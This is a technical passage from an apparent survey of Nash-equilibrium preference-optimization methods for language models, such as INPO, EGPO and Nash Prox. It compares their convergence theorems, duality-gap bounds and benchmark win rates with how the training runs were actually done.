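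The original gap can be misleading in the same way. Near the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors, two policies with the same KL divergence can have gaps that differ by a factor of two, depending on which response they overplay. Chen and colleagues recommend analysing KL divergence because the gaps in their OMWU runs are noisy. Both quantities are easy to plot in a small tabular game. For the contextual game, plotting the KL divergence from the regularized Nash policy would help distinguish instability from a temporary rise in the gap.

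### What a few responses cannot test

Coverage is almost guaranteed in these games. With 100 uniformly sampled pairs per update, each of ten responses appears about 20 times. Under Zhou and colleagues' random reference policy, even the least likely response typically has a probability of around 1%. INPO's exploration failure requires a decisive response that is almost never sampled, and none of these games is designed to include one. It is also easy to sample uniformly from ten responses, as EGPO's single-step loss requires.

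The bias from the penalty looks small in these games for a similar reason. If a reference model gives each of a response's 200 tokens a probability of 1/2, the upper limit on the bias at β = 0.001 is 0.28, compared with 0.0046 in the ten-response games. The actual bias may be much smaller, but measuring it would require checking every opponent, which isn't feasible.

In other respects, random games are probably harder than real preferences. When every win rate is independent and uniform, on average one in four triples of responses forms a cycle, and only about 2% of ten-response games have a response that beats all others. Human preferences between an excellent answer and a poor one are presumably much more consistent. Corrections for cycling may therefore matter less for language models than they do in these simulations.

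Small games also leave out generalization between similar responses. Their options are unrelated, so a vote between two of ten options gives no information about the other eight.

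## Language-model training runs

Researchers can't compute the duality gap for a language model because no program can check every possible opponent, so they report win rates against a few other models instead. Four studies cover most of the algorithms. Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with SPPO and iterative DPO. Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with MPO, two versions of Nash-MD and two of online IPO. Tiapkin and colleagues compared Nash Prox with online IPO and online DPO. Nan and colleagues compared INPO and the exploration method XPO with DENPO, a version of ENPO whose compute requirements are low enough for language models.

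| | INPO | EGPO | Nash Prox | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on instructions | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on instructions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Length of training | 3 rounds | 10 passes over the prompts | 1 pass, about 2,505 updates | 3 rounds |
| Prompts | 20,000 new ones per round | Safety prompts, reused in every pass | About 80,200 | 20,000 per round |
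| Judge in training | Reward model or preference model | Preference model | Preference model | Reward model |
| Choice of pairs | Best against worst of 8 | Two random samples at temperature 2 | Two random samples | Two random samples |
| β | About 0.0017 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0006 to 0.0025 |
| Policy reported | Last | Two best of ten checkpoints | Best of several settings | Last, averaged over three runs |

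A reward model scores each response separately, while a preference model reads two responses together and picks one.

Liu and colleagues used COMAL to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, with INPO as the solver for each regularized game. The ONPO paper describes about three rounds as typical and also uses the last policy as the output.

Two older methods, SPPO and direct Nash optimization (DNO, 2024), are based on each response's win rate against the current policy. SPPO estimates this rate by comparing all sampled responses with each other. The practical version of DNO uses the DPO loss instead, so Zhang and colleagues regard it as an online form of DPO. Nash-MD-PG is the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD.

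### INPO's three rounds beside its theorem

INPO selects a training pair from the eight responses to each prompt by running a knockout tournament judged by a preference model. The first four matches split the responses into winners and losers. Three more matches among the winners find the best response, and three among the losers find the worst. An eleventh match compares the best with the worst, and its result determines whether the model trains on the pair. Comparing every pair of responses would take 28 matches.

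This selection violates the sampling condition of INPO's loss. In the earlier two-response example, it made the step more than three times as large as it should have been.

INPO discards a pair if the worst response beats the best in the eleventh match. The worst response lost its first match, and the response that beat it either won the tournament or lost to a response that did at least as well. A chain of wins therefore always leads from the best response to the worst. If the worst then beats the best, the judge's preferences form a cycle, unless a tie or an inconsistent answer caused the result. Discarding these pairs probably removes many judging errors, but it also removes direct evidence of the cycles that motivate the game.

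The theorem also assumes that every update changes the policy on every prompt, but in the run each prompt appears in only one round. A tabular policy, which learns nothing about one prompt from another, would therefore get only one update per training prompt and would not change on benchmark prompts. So every improvement on a benchmark comes from generalization between prompts, which the theorem does not model.

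The step size does not follow the theorem's schedule either. Zhang and colleagues tried five values and chose η = 200 for all rounds, with ηβ fixed at one third. The loss then trains the policy to raise the winner's log-odds over the loser to 100 nats above their value under the weighted combination of the current and reference policies, however strong or weak the judge's preference. Each round has at most 20,000 pairs, so one pass with a batch size of 128 takes at most 157 gradient steps and may end well short of that target.

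Training data cannot contain cyclic preferences over responses when a reward model is the judge. Zhang and colleagues used such a judge in half of their INPO runs, and Nan and colleagues used one throughout. Those runs can show whether an algorithm trains well, but not whether it handles cyclic preferences.

### What MPO plays against

In their practical objective for MPO, Wang and colleagues draw the opponent's response from the reference policy, whereas MPO's theorem assumes it comes from the current policy.

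This changes the result of a round. Writing π_n for the current reference policy, a fully trained round produces the best response to it:

π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_n)/β)

This objective amounts to running multiplicative weights on the original game, and in rock-paper-scissors the last policy spirals away from equilibrium. Stopping a round before it converges makes the step smaller, which slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. Real preferences may contain too few cycles for this to matter, but MPO's last-policy guarantee does not apply to this objective.

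### INPO against SPPO and iterative DPO

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on three benchmarks, using GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting the win rate for differences in length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and compares answers with those of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions and rates answers from 1 to 10.

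| Training method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| INPO without the KL penalty | Reward model | 35.4% | 33.6% | 8.10 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
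| INPO without the KL penalty | Preference model | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

INPO does best in every column. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to general preferences, since results are mostly better with the preference model than with the reward model. On AlpacaEval, INPO leads iterative DPO by 14.1 points with the preference model and by 9.3 points when both use the reward model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences. Most of INPO's advantage over DPO therefore has another source, perhaps its loss or its tuned step size.

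The preference model may also simply be more accurate. Iterative DPO assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, yet its Arena-Hard score rises by 5.4 points with the same change of judge.

INPO's lead is smaller when training starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, INPO reaches 41.8%, SPPO 39.2% and iterative DPO 35.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model's earlier preference training left less room for improvement. After INPO training, the model's average on six academic benchmarks is almost unchanged, going from 57.8 to 57.9, but its score for following explicit instructions falls from 47.6 to 42.6. SPPO and iterative DPO cause similar drops.

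### The test without the KL penalty

The last policy of mirror descent converges only in the regularized game, so removing the penalty from INPO should matter a great deal in a long run. After three rounds, removing the penalty lowers the AlpacaEval score by 1.0 or 2.2 points and the Arena-Hard score by 1.3 or 1.1 points, depending on the judge.

All six comparisons favour the penalty, and Zhang and colleagues call the margin clear, but the comparisons come from only two pairs of models. The standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 on Arena-Hard, although using the same prompts for both models removes some of it. Scores also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points on Arena-Hard across the three INPO runs by Nan and colleagues at their default setting.

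The update formula predicts a small effect for so short a run. If each round updated every prompt exactly, the final policy's log-odds relative to the reference policy would depend on a weighted sum of the win rates from the three rounds. Without the penalty, each round has weight η. With the penalty at ηβ = 1/3, the weights are 4η/9, 2η/3 and η, in order. The penalty thus reduces the total weight by about 30% and makes recent rounds count for more. Three rounds are too few for it to turn a spiral into convergence, so the test provides little evidence about which equilibrium INPO would approach.

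COMAL provides a different test of the penalty because it moves its reference policy during training. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained with COMAL from Llama-3-8B-Instruct wins 64.2% of the time against INPO, 60.2% against iterative IPO and 90.4% against the starting model. With Qwen2.5-7B, COMAL wins at least 56.8% of the time against every method they compared it with.

This seems to conflict with the INPO test, where weakening the penalty slightly hurt performance. One possible reason is that the COMAL comparison is judged by the preference oracle that the algorithm is meant to optimize, while INPO's benchmarks are judged by GPT-4 models. A model that moves further from its starting point may gain more when judged by the oracle than by GPT-4.

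### EGPO's pairwise comparisons

The EGPO study follows its theorem more closely in some respects. Zhou and colleagues revisit prompts, take single gradient steps instead of solving an inner problem, and use the same judge for training and evaluation. Responses are at most 64 tokens long, and the prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about potentially harmful requests. The main departure from the theorem is that they sample at temperature 2, which is far from the uniform sampling that the exact update needs.

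Training produced ten checkpoints per algorithm. Zhou and colleagues measured each checkpoint's win rate against the reference policy, kept the two best, and compared them across algorithms on 100 prompts with ten responses each. The table below uses the checkpoint with the highest such win rate. "Mirror descent" means online IPO with pairs sampled at temperature 2, and "policy gradient" means online IPO with pairs from the current policy.

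| Winner (epoch) | vs MPO | vs Nash-MD | vs mirror descent | vs policy gradient | vs Nash-MD-PG | vs reference policy | Final epoch vs reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO (8) | 52.1% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 64.8% | 73.6% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| MPO (7) | | 52.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| Nash-MD (10) | | | 53.6% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Mirror descent (6) | | | | 58.6% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
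| Policy gradient (6) | | | | | 62.3% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG (4) | | | | | | 55.2% | 53.1% |

EGPO beats every other method, though its lead over MPO is close to the sampling error. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the error may be larger because each prompt is used in ten comparisons.

EGPO's theorem gives a guarantee for the last policy, so the last checkpoint would have been the natural one to compare. The choice of checkpoint changes EGPO's win rate against the reference policy by only about two points. It matters more for MPO, whose win rate stays below 59% for the first six epochs, jumps to 71.9% in the seventh, and then falls in every later epoch.

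Zhou and colleagues see a sign of non-transitive preferences in Nash-MD doing slightly better than MPO against the reference policy but losing to MPO in direct comparison. These results contain no cycle, since the six algorithms and the reference policy can be ranked in the order of the table, with each one beating everything below it. The evidence is also statistically weak. The two win rates over the reference policy differ by one point, and MPO's win rates in the four direct comparisons range from 50.8% to 53.6%.

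Even a real cycle between models would not show that the judge's preferences over responses are cyclic. Suppose a judge always prefers the higher score, and three models each produce three responses equally often, with these scores:

| Model | Scores | Wins against |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, 5 times in 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, 5 times in 9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, 5 times in 9 |

The models form a cycle even though a single score determines every preference. The Nash policy here is still to produce the response with score 9 every time. Finding cycles that affect the equilibrium requires comparing individual responses to the same prompt, as in INPO's discarded pairs.

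### Nash Prox against online IPO and online DPO

Tiapkin and colleagues ran many more updates than the three-round studies, but each was a single gradient step on 32 prompts. Their theorem requires batches to grow during training, but the run kept them at 32. As in the INPO run, no prompt appeared twice. Training used low-rank adapters and took about 11 hours on two GPUs, with a third for the judge. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations would have needed around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

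A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, judged the results:

| | vs starting model | vs online IPO | vs online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 56.3% | 53.4% |
| Online DPO | 93.3% | 52.8% | |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | | |

The 99.9% confidence intervals are about ±1.7 points for comparisons between trained models and ±1.1 points or less for comparisons with the starting model. They account for uncertainty from sampling judgments but not for variation between training runs.

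Tiapkin and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its choice changed with the order. In the preference game, each of these would count as half a win for each side. If they are counted that way and the 40% applies to every pairing, Nash Prox stays ahead, but its win rate falls to about 53.8% against online IPO and 52.1% against online DPO.

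Tuning complicates the comparison further. For each method, Tiapkin and colleagues chose the setting with the best win rate over the starting model, using the same judge as in the final evaluation. This gave β = 0.001 for Nash Prox and 0.01 for the two baselines, so Nash Prox and online IPO aim at different regularized Nash policies. Nash Prox also has a second penalty, of strength 0.01, for leaving its slowly moving target, so its total penalty is similar to online IPO's. The target may have kept training stable with a weaker pull towards the reference policy, since online IPO did better with β = 0.01 than with 0.001. Or Nash Prox may have benefited from having an additional setting to tune.

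Online DPO came second in the language-model run, ahead of online IPO. This result fits poorly with the general argument for methods designed for the preference game, because online DPO is not one of them and it diverged in the same team's simulation. Either the preferences in this run were close enough to the Bradley–Terry model that DPO's reliance on it did little harm, or other details of training mattered more.

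### INPO with larger steps

Nan and colleagues trained every configuration three times, so their study is the most informative about reliability. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and varied η. The figures are averages over the three runs, and gpt-4o-mini judged all results except those in the second AlpacaEval column.

| Method | η | β | AlpacaEval, gpt-4o-mini | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
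|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% | 6.64 |
| XPO | | | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% | 6.91 |
| INPO | 133 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 6.99 |
| INPO | 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 44.2% | 48.6% | 6.92 |
| INPO | 533 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 39.6% | 38.7% | 6.47 |
| INPO | 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 26.8% | 17.7% | 5.38 |
| DENPO | 133 | 0.0025 | 52.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% | 6.93 |
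| DENPO | 267 | 0.0025 | 52.6% | 45.5% | 53.1% | 6.97 |
| DENPO | 533 | 0.00125 | 57.6% | 47.5% | 51.4% | 7.04 |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 0.000625 | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% | 7.04 |

At the largest step size, INPO ended below its starting model on all four measures in every run, and DENPO ended above it. This is strong evidence that INPO as implemented is sensitive to its settings, but weaker evidence about the effect of step size itself, because β also falls in the last two rows of each group. Only the change from η = 133 to 267 keeps β fixed, and over that change INPO's win rates fall by 1 to 2.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

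The difference is smaller when each method uses its best setting. DENPO leads INPO by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval with gpt-4o-mini as judge, about 7.5 standard errors. Its lead is 2.1 points (2.3 standard errors) on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3 points (2.6 standard errors) on Arena-Hard, which is weak evidence with three runs each. At the smallest step, INPO is slightly ahead on every measure.

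Cycling cannot explain the collapse. The training judge is a reward model, so a response's win rate against any policy rises with its score. An exact update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score, and the pull back towards the reference policy preserves this ordering as long as ηβ is at most 1. Here ηβ is at most two thirds. With exact updates at any of these step sizes, every later policy therefore shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses relative to the reference policy, and the training judge prefers it to the starting model at least half the time.

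The cause must therefore be something the exact theorem leaves out. The training judge may reward qualities that the evaluation judges penalize, but DENPO had the same training judge, η and β and still improved, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The choice of pairs is a plausible cause. For INPO, Nan and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward margins. At η = 1,067, the loss has a target shift of 533 nats for every retained pair.

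DENPO instead uses every prompt, takes two random responses, and compares them with four more from the current policy. If these comparisons enter the loss as they do in ENPO, two equally good responses get a target near zero, so a large η does not force their probabilities apart. DENPO also adds a term that keeps the new policy close to the current one, and an explorer that collects unusual responses. Nan and colleagues credit stabilization and exploration for the improvement. Both may have helped, but the pairs, targets, stabilizing term and explorer all change at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Nor does it establish that INPO's problem was the one its lower bound describes, a failure to find rare responses.

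### Why these win rates do not measure the duality gap

A test against a few opponents gives only a lower limit on the duality gap, because a stronger opponent may exist:

gap(π) ≥ 2·(highest win rate of any tested opponent − 1/2)

In the EGPO study, the strongest tested opponent of the final Nash-MD checkpoint is EGPO's fifth checkpoint, which wins 55.4% of the time. Nash-MD's gap in the original game is therefore at least about 0.11, apart from sampling error. COMAL's 64.2% win rate over INPO similarly implies a gap of at least 0.28 for that INPO model. No tested opponent beats EGPO or COMAL on average, so the formula gives them a lower bound of zero, which holds for every policy.

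A high win rate over a weak opponent does not tighten this bound. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock has a 94% win rate, counting ties as half a win, against an opponent who plays scissors 88% of the time and rock otherwise, but loses every game to a player who always plays paper. Nash Prox has the same 94% win rate over its starting model.

The bound also applies only to the judge that produced the win rates. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 21.2% on Arena-Hard in the INPO study and 36.4% in the DENPO study, against answers from the same GPT-4 model. The main known difference is the judge, which was GPT-4 Turbo in one study and gpt-4o-mini in the other, though the generation settings may also differ. A model trained to equilibrium for one judge can be far from equilibrium for another. AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate is also not the payoff of either player in the preference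 game.

For the regularized game, win rates are not enough, because the payoff includes both players' penalties. Measuring a model's KL divergence from the reference policy would give a simple check. The regularized Nash policy must have a payoff of at least 1/2 against the reference policy, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (win rate over π_ref − 1/2)/β

EGPO's best checkpoint wins 77.4% of the time with β = 0.1, so a divergence above 2.74 nats would prove that the checkpoint had not reached the regularized Nash policy. INPO's β is much smaller, which raises the limit to as much as 300 nats, so a policy would rarely fail this check.

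Developers could also build stronger opponents easily. One is the trained model with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and submits the one the judge ranks highest. Suppose the judge always prefers the response with the higher score and ties never occur. The best of eight responses then beats a ninth from the same model 8 times in 9, because each of the nine is equally likely to have the highest score. The model's gap in the original game is therefore at least 0.78, however high its win rates over other models. The bound approaches 1 as n grows. With this kind of judge, only a model that almost always gives a top-scoring answer can have a small gap, so a language model with varied responses cannot be near equilibrium in the original game. A judge that returns probabilities close to one half for similar answers would give a much lower bound.

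A more general test would be to freeze the finished model and train a second model to beat it, with the judge's preference as the reward. Because the frozen model does not change, this is ordinary reinforcement learning and avoids the cycling of self-play. The opponent's win rate on new prompts gives a lower bound on the gap, and adding both KL penalties gives a lower bound for the regularized game. If the opponent gains no advantage, the result is less conclusive, since its training may have missed the same rare responses as the original training. Starting opponents from several different models would reduce that risk.

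## The bounds evaluated for a three-round run

Without such a test, the convergence theorems are the only assurance that a finished model is close to equilibrium. Their bounds depend on β, the step size and the number of rounds, so anyone can calculate them for a run with published settings.

The default INPO run by Nan and colleagues is a fair test case because its settings are similar to those of other three-round runs. It uses β = 0.0025 and an inverse step size of 0.0075, so η is about 133 and ηβ is 1/3. It has three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with responses of at most 512 tokens and 109 gradient steps per round. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume that the theorems' main conditions hold: exact win rates, a tabular policy, and one exact update for every prompt per round.

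### The starting distance is at most 200 nats

The regularized Nash policy π* has a payoff of at least 1/2 against the reference policy, and no win rate exceeds 1, so KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is at most 1/(2β), or 200 nats at this β. This bound holds before any training, so a theorem whose bound after training is above 200 nats adds nothing. Pinsker's inequality limits win rates only when the divergence is below 2 nats, so a useful theorem has to guarantee at least a hundredfold reduction.

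The starting distance can come close to the limit of 200 nats. If the judge always prefers the response with the higher score, ties never occur, and each individual response is very unlikely, solving the equilibrium equation gives a starting distance of 1/(2β) − log(1/β), or 194 nats.

### What the theorems about the last policy guarantee

INPO's theorem, with its shrinking steps, bounds the divergence after T updates by 32C²/(β²(T+1)), where C is at least 1. For three rounds this is at least

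32/(0.0025² × 4) = 1,280,000 nats

The bound falls below 200 only when T + 1 exceeds 32/(0.0025² × 200) = 25,600. Nan and colleagues measured about 0.9 hours per INPO round on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, 25,600 rounds would take about 2.6 years, and the guarantee would then be no better than the one that holds before training.

The run kept its step size constant, so the one-step version of the theorem fits it better. Zhang and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ηβ, here 2/3, and adds at most 8C²η², here about 142,000 nats. Starting from 200 nats, the bound after three rounds is about 300,000, and with more rounds it rises towards 8C²η/β, or about 427,000. Even without the added term, the bound after three rounds would be (2/3)³, or 30%, of the initial divergence, which is 59 nats.

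The next table compares this with the other theorems about the last policy, using the same β and starting distance. Every method except the second uses the step sizes its theorem allows.

| Result | Bound after three updates | Updates until the bound is 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, published schedule | 1,280,000 nats | about 2.56 million |
| INPO, the run's constant step | about 300,000 nats | never |
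| Nash-MD, published schedule | 320,000 nats | about 640,000 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, η = 0.01 | 199.99 nats | about 184,000 |
| EGPO as published, eight responses | 199.9 nats | about 31,000 |
| EGPO with η = 1/(1+β), any number of responses | 198.5 nats | about 1,840 |

The EGPO figure for eight responses follows from the published limit on the step size, 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), which is about 0.059. At that step size, each update removes a fraction ηβ = 0.000147 of the divergence, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes log(100)/0.000147, or about 31,000, updates. A real prompt has so many more possible responses that the published step size would be too small to use.

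Noise weakens the EGPO guarantee further. With one vote per estimate and eight responses, the noise floor published by Zhou and colleagues is log(24)/0.0025, or about 1,270 nats, more than six times the starting distance. The proximal-point theorem by Tiapkin and colleagues also has a floor of 2δ/β², where δ measures how inexactly each round solves its game. A floor of 0.1 nats requires a δ of about 3×10⁻⁷, so the payoffs of all responses, penalties included, would have to agree to within about 0.06 percentage points at the end of every round.

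### What the average policy would need

In the original game, the bound for the average iterate is also uninformative after three rounds. It depends on D, which is at least log|Y|. With 512-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log|Y| is 512 × log(50,000), or about 5,540. (Llama 3's larger vocabulary makes D larger.) At D = 5,540, a bound of √(D/T) is about 43 after three rounds, although no policy can have a gap above 1. The bound falls to 0.1 after about 554,000 rounds, and the explicit version derived earlier, √(2D/T), takes twice as many.

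ONPO's corrected bound of (4D + 1)/T requires about 222,000 rounds. In the regularized game, the best opponent can be at most 1/β = 400 nats from the reference policy, so replacing D with 400 lowers the requirement to about 40,000 rounds, up to a constant.

### The exponential lower bound allows failure

In the three-response game built by Nan and colleagues, INPO leaves its reference policy with probability at most δ if 4n(T+1) ≤ δ·e^(1/(4β)). With three rounds (T = 3) of n = 20,000 pairs each, the left side is 320,000. On the right, 1/(4β) is 100, so the exponential is about 2.7×10⁴³. The condition therefore holds even for δ = 10⁻³⁷, which means INPO almost certainly learns nothing in that game.

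In that game the decisive responses have a reference probability of e^(−100). Most individual long texts are rarer than that. A 512-token response falls below e^(−100) if its tokens have a typical probability under 82%. Whether the run finds good responses depends on the probability of the whole kind of answer to which they belong. If a better kind makes up 1% of the reference model's answers, it appears among the eight samples for about 8% of prompts, or some 1,500 prompts per round. The run generated 480,000 responses, so it would probably miss a kind of answer that occurs less than once in ten million samples. The type of failure described in the proposition is therefore possible at these settings, but only on prompts where good answers are extremely rare.

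The algorithms designed to avoid the exponential factor also give no guarantee for a run of this size. At β = 0.0025, ENPO's bound on average regret becomes informative only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds. BENPO needs about 36 million votes for an average gap of 0.1, again assuming 1,000 candidate preference models and d_P = 10. The INPO run used about 600,000 comparisons. Collecting 60 times as many may be feasible, but BENPO's computations are impractical for text.

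### An uninformative bound is not evidence of failure

None of these theorems guarantees anything about the three-round policy, which might be close to equilibrium or far from it. A bound of 1.28 million nats is compatible with both. A theorem would be evidence of failure only if it gave a lower bound on the error in the game the run played. The exponential result gives a lower bound, but for a game chosen to make INPO fail.

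The run did produce a better model, according to its benchmarks. Four explanations seem plausible: the constants are loose, the starting model was already good, the judge's preferences were nearly transitive, and training generalized across prompts. They could all be true, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

### Loose constants explain only part of it

The constants are certainly loose. Three exact updates at this step size cannot lower any response's log-probability by more than 281 nats relative to the reference policy, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Adding the starting distance gives a ceiling of about 481 nats on the divergence from π*, whatever the preferences. INPO's bound is more than 2,000 times higher. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, plain mirror descent often kept pace with EGPO, which also suggests that the constants are loose.

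Three updates can do well in easy games. In the earlier game, where y₁ beats y₂ 60% of the time and has a reference probability of 1%, one exact update with η = 133 raises the log-odds of y₁ by 13.3, which brings its probability to 99.98%. After three updates, the policy has covered 70% of the change in log-odds that equilibrium requires, and its gap in the original game is practically zero.

But the same three updates can make the policy much worse. In rock-paper-scissors with the lopsided reference policy (60% rock, 20% paper, 20% scissors), the first update moves almost all probability to paper and the second moves it to scissors. After the third, the policy still plays scissors more than 99.9% of the time. Its duality gap in the original game rises from 0.4 to almost 1, and its divergence from the regularized Nash policy rises from 0.14 to about 31 nats.

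So better constants could not produce a strong guarantee for every game at these settings. The step size is about 13,000 times the limit in the magnetic mirror descent theorem. A theorem that covered this run would have to assume something about the preferences.

### Nearly transitive judges

The obvious candidate is that preferences contain few cycles. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, develop a theory along these lines, starting from a utility U(x, y) that is large when people prefer response y to response x. They ask how closely a sum g(x) + f(y) can approximate this utility. Let u be the largest error under the best choice of g and f. If u is zero, the regularized Nash policy is the same as the RLHF policy with reward f.

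Their most relevant result is for small u and an algorithm that plays the best response to its previous policy in each round. The first round gives approximately the RLHF policy whose reward is each response's average utility against the reference policy. The second round adds a correction for the part of U that no reward captures. Later rounds change the policy by amounts small compared with u. If this applied to INPO, it would explain why two or three rounds are enough, but INPO with ηβ = 1/3 takes only part of a best-response step in each round.

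At β = 0.0025 it almost certainly doesn't apply. Koriyama and Liang give the KL penalty a weight of one, so in the preference game U corresponds to P/β, and every departure from additivity is multiplied by 400. Consider three responses with evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, where each beats the next 63.4% of the time and the best beats the worst 75.0% of the time. These preferences come from a single reward, but win rates are not a linear function of reward. The best additive approximation is off by 0.6 percentage points, which multiplied by 400 gives u = 2.4. For their own Markov chain method, Koriyama and Liang prove that each step multiplies the distance to the limit by at most min(1 − e^(−2u), u). At u = 2.4 that is 0.992, so three steps are guaranteed to reduce the distance by only about 2%.

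u can be large because preferences are cyclic or merely because they are decisive, so reading it as a measure of cycles, as they do, is also a problem. A judge that strictly ranks n responses and always prefers the higher-ranked one has a largest error of 1/2 − 1/n before the division by β. For 100 responses this is 0.49, almost the same as the 0.5 of rock-paper-scissors.

Even so, the absence of cycles probably matters a great deal. The training judge in this run was a reward model, so exact updates could not have failed as they do in rock-paper-scissors. This doesn't show whether people, or preference models that compare two responses directly, are nearly transitive. The language-model studies offer little evidence on that, though INPO's discarded pairs would be an easy place to look.

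### A good model can be far from equilibrium

With a transitive judge, a policy can improve greatly without coming much closer to π*. With the judge that always prefers the higher score, after three exact updates at the run's settings, most of the policy's responses are as good as roughly the best one in 2.4 million from the reference policy, and it beats the reference policy almost every time. But its divergence from π* has fallen only from 194 to about 184 nats, and its regularized gap from 0.970 to 0.965.

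Real training makes much less progress than exact updates would, but it also needs much less. Under the same judge, a policy that returns the best of 16 reference responses beats the reference policy 94% of the time, which is about the win rate that Nash Prox reached over its starting model. That best-of-16 policy is only 1.8 nats from the reference policy.

This is also why the quality of the starting model matters. If good answers already appear among a handful of samples, training only has to make them more common. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that their results on academic benchmarks reflect alignment making better use of knowledge and abilities from earlier training. INPO raised an instruction-tuned model's average over six benchmarks from 55.5 to 60.0. Most of the increase came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (53.4 to 64.9), grade-school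 mathematics (73.4 to 80.8) and following explicit instructions (35.2 to 41.6). Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed (62.4 to 63.1), and those on difficult science questions fell slightly. SPPO and iterative DPO produced much the same pattern.

The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A direct test would sample many answers from the starting model and check how often they include one as good as the trained model's typical answer.

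### Generalization across prompts

Generalization has the most direct evidence of the four, because every gain on a benchmark prompt depends on it. Tiapkin and colleagues also used held-out prompts and different models for the training judge and the final judge, so memorized answers or one judge's quirks are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Counting "three rounds" is also misleading because the network generalizes. It takes 109 gradient steps in each round, and training on one prompt can change its responses to thousands of others, but these changes may not move the policy towards π*.

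One result from Nan and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the run was converging faster than the bounds suggest. For a comparison at equal compute, they continued the strongest INPO variant from one set of training runs to six rounds. It ended at 45.6% on AlpacaEval, with gpt-4o-mini as judge, and 33.8% on Arena-Hard, down from 54.0% and 51.8% at the best earlier checkpoint.

This result comes from a single run and has at least two possible explanations. Repeated approximate updates may have damaged the model in ways that exact updates would not. Or the model may have kept improving according to its training judge while getting worse according to the others. The second is a serious possibility at such a small β. In the example with the strict judge, a typical response from π* scores higher than all but a fraction e^(−200) of the reference policy's responses, and a reward model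 can't be expected to be reliable on such responses. If the second explanation is right, some of the benefit of a three-round run may come from stopping long before equilibrium. Comparing the six-round and three-round models using the training judge would help distinguish these explanations.
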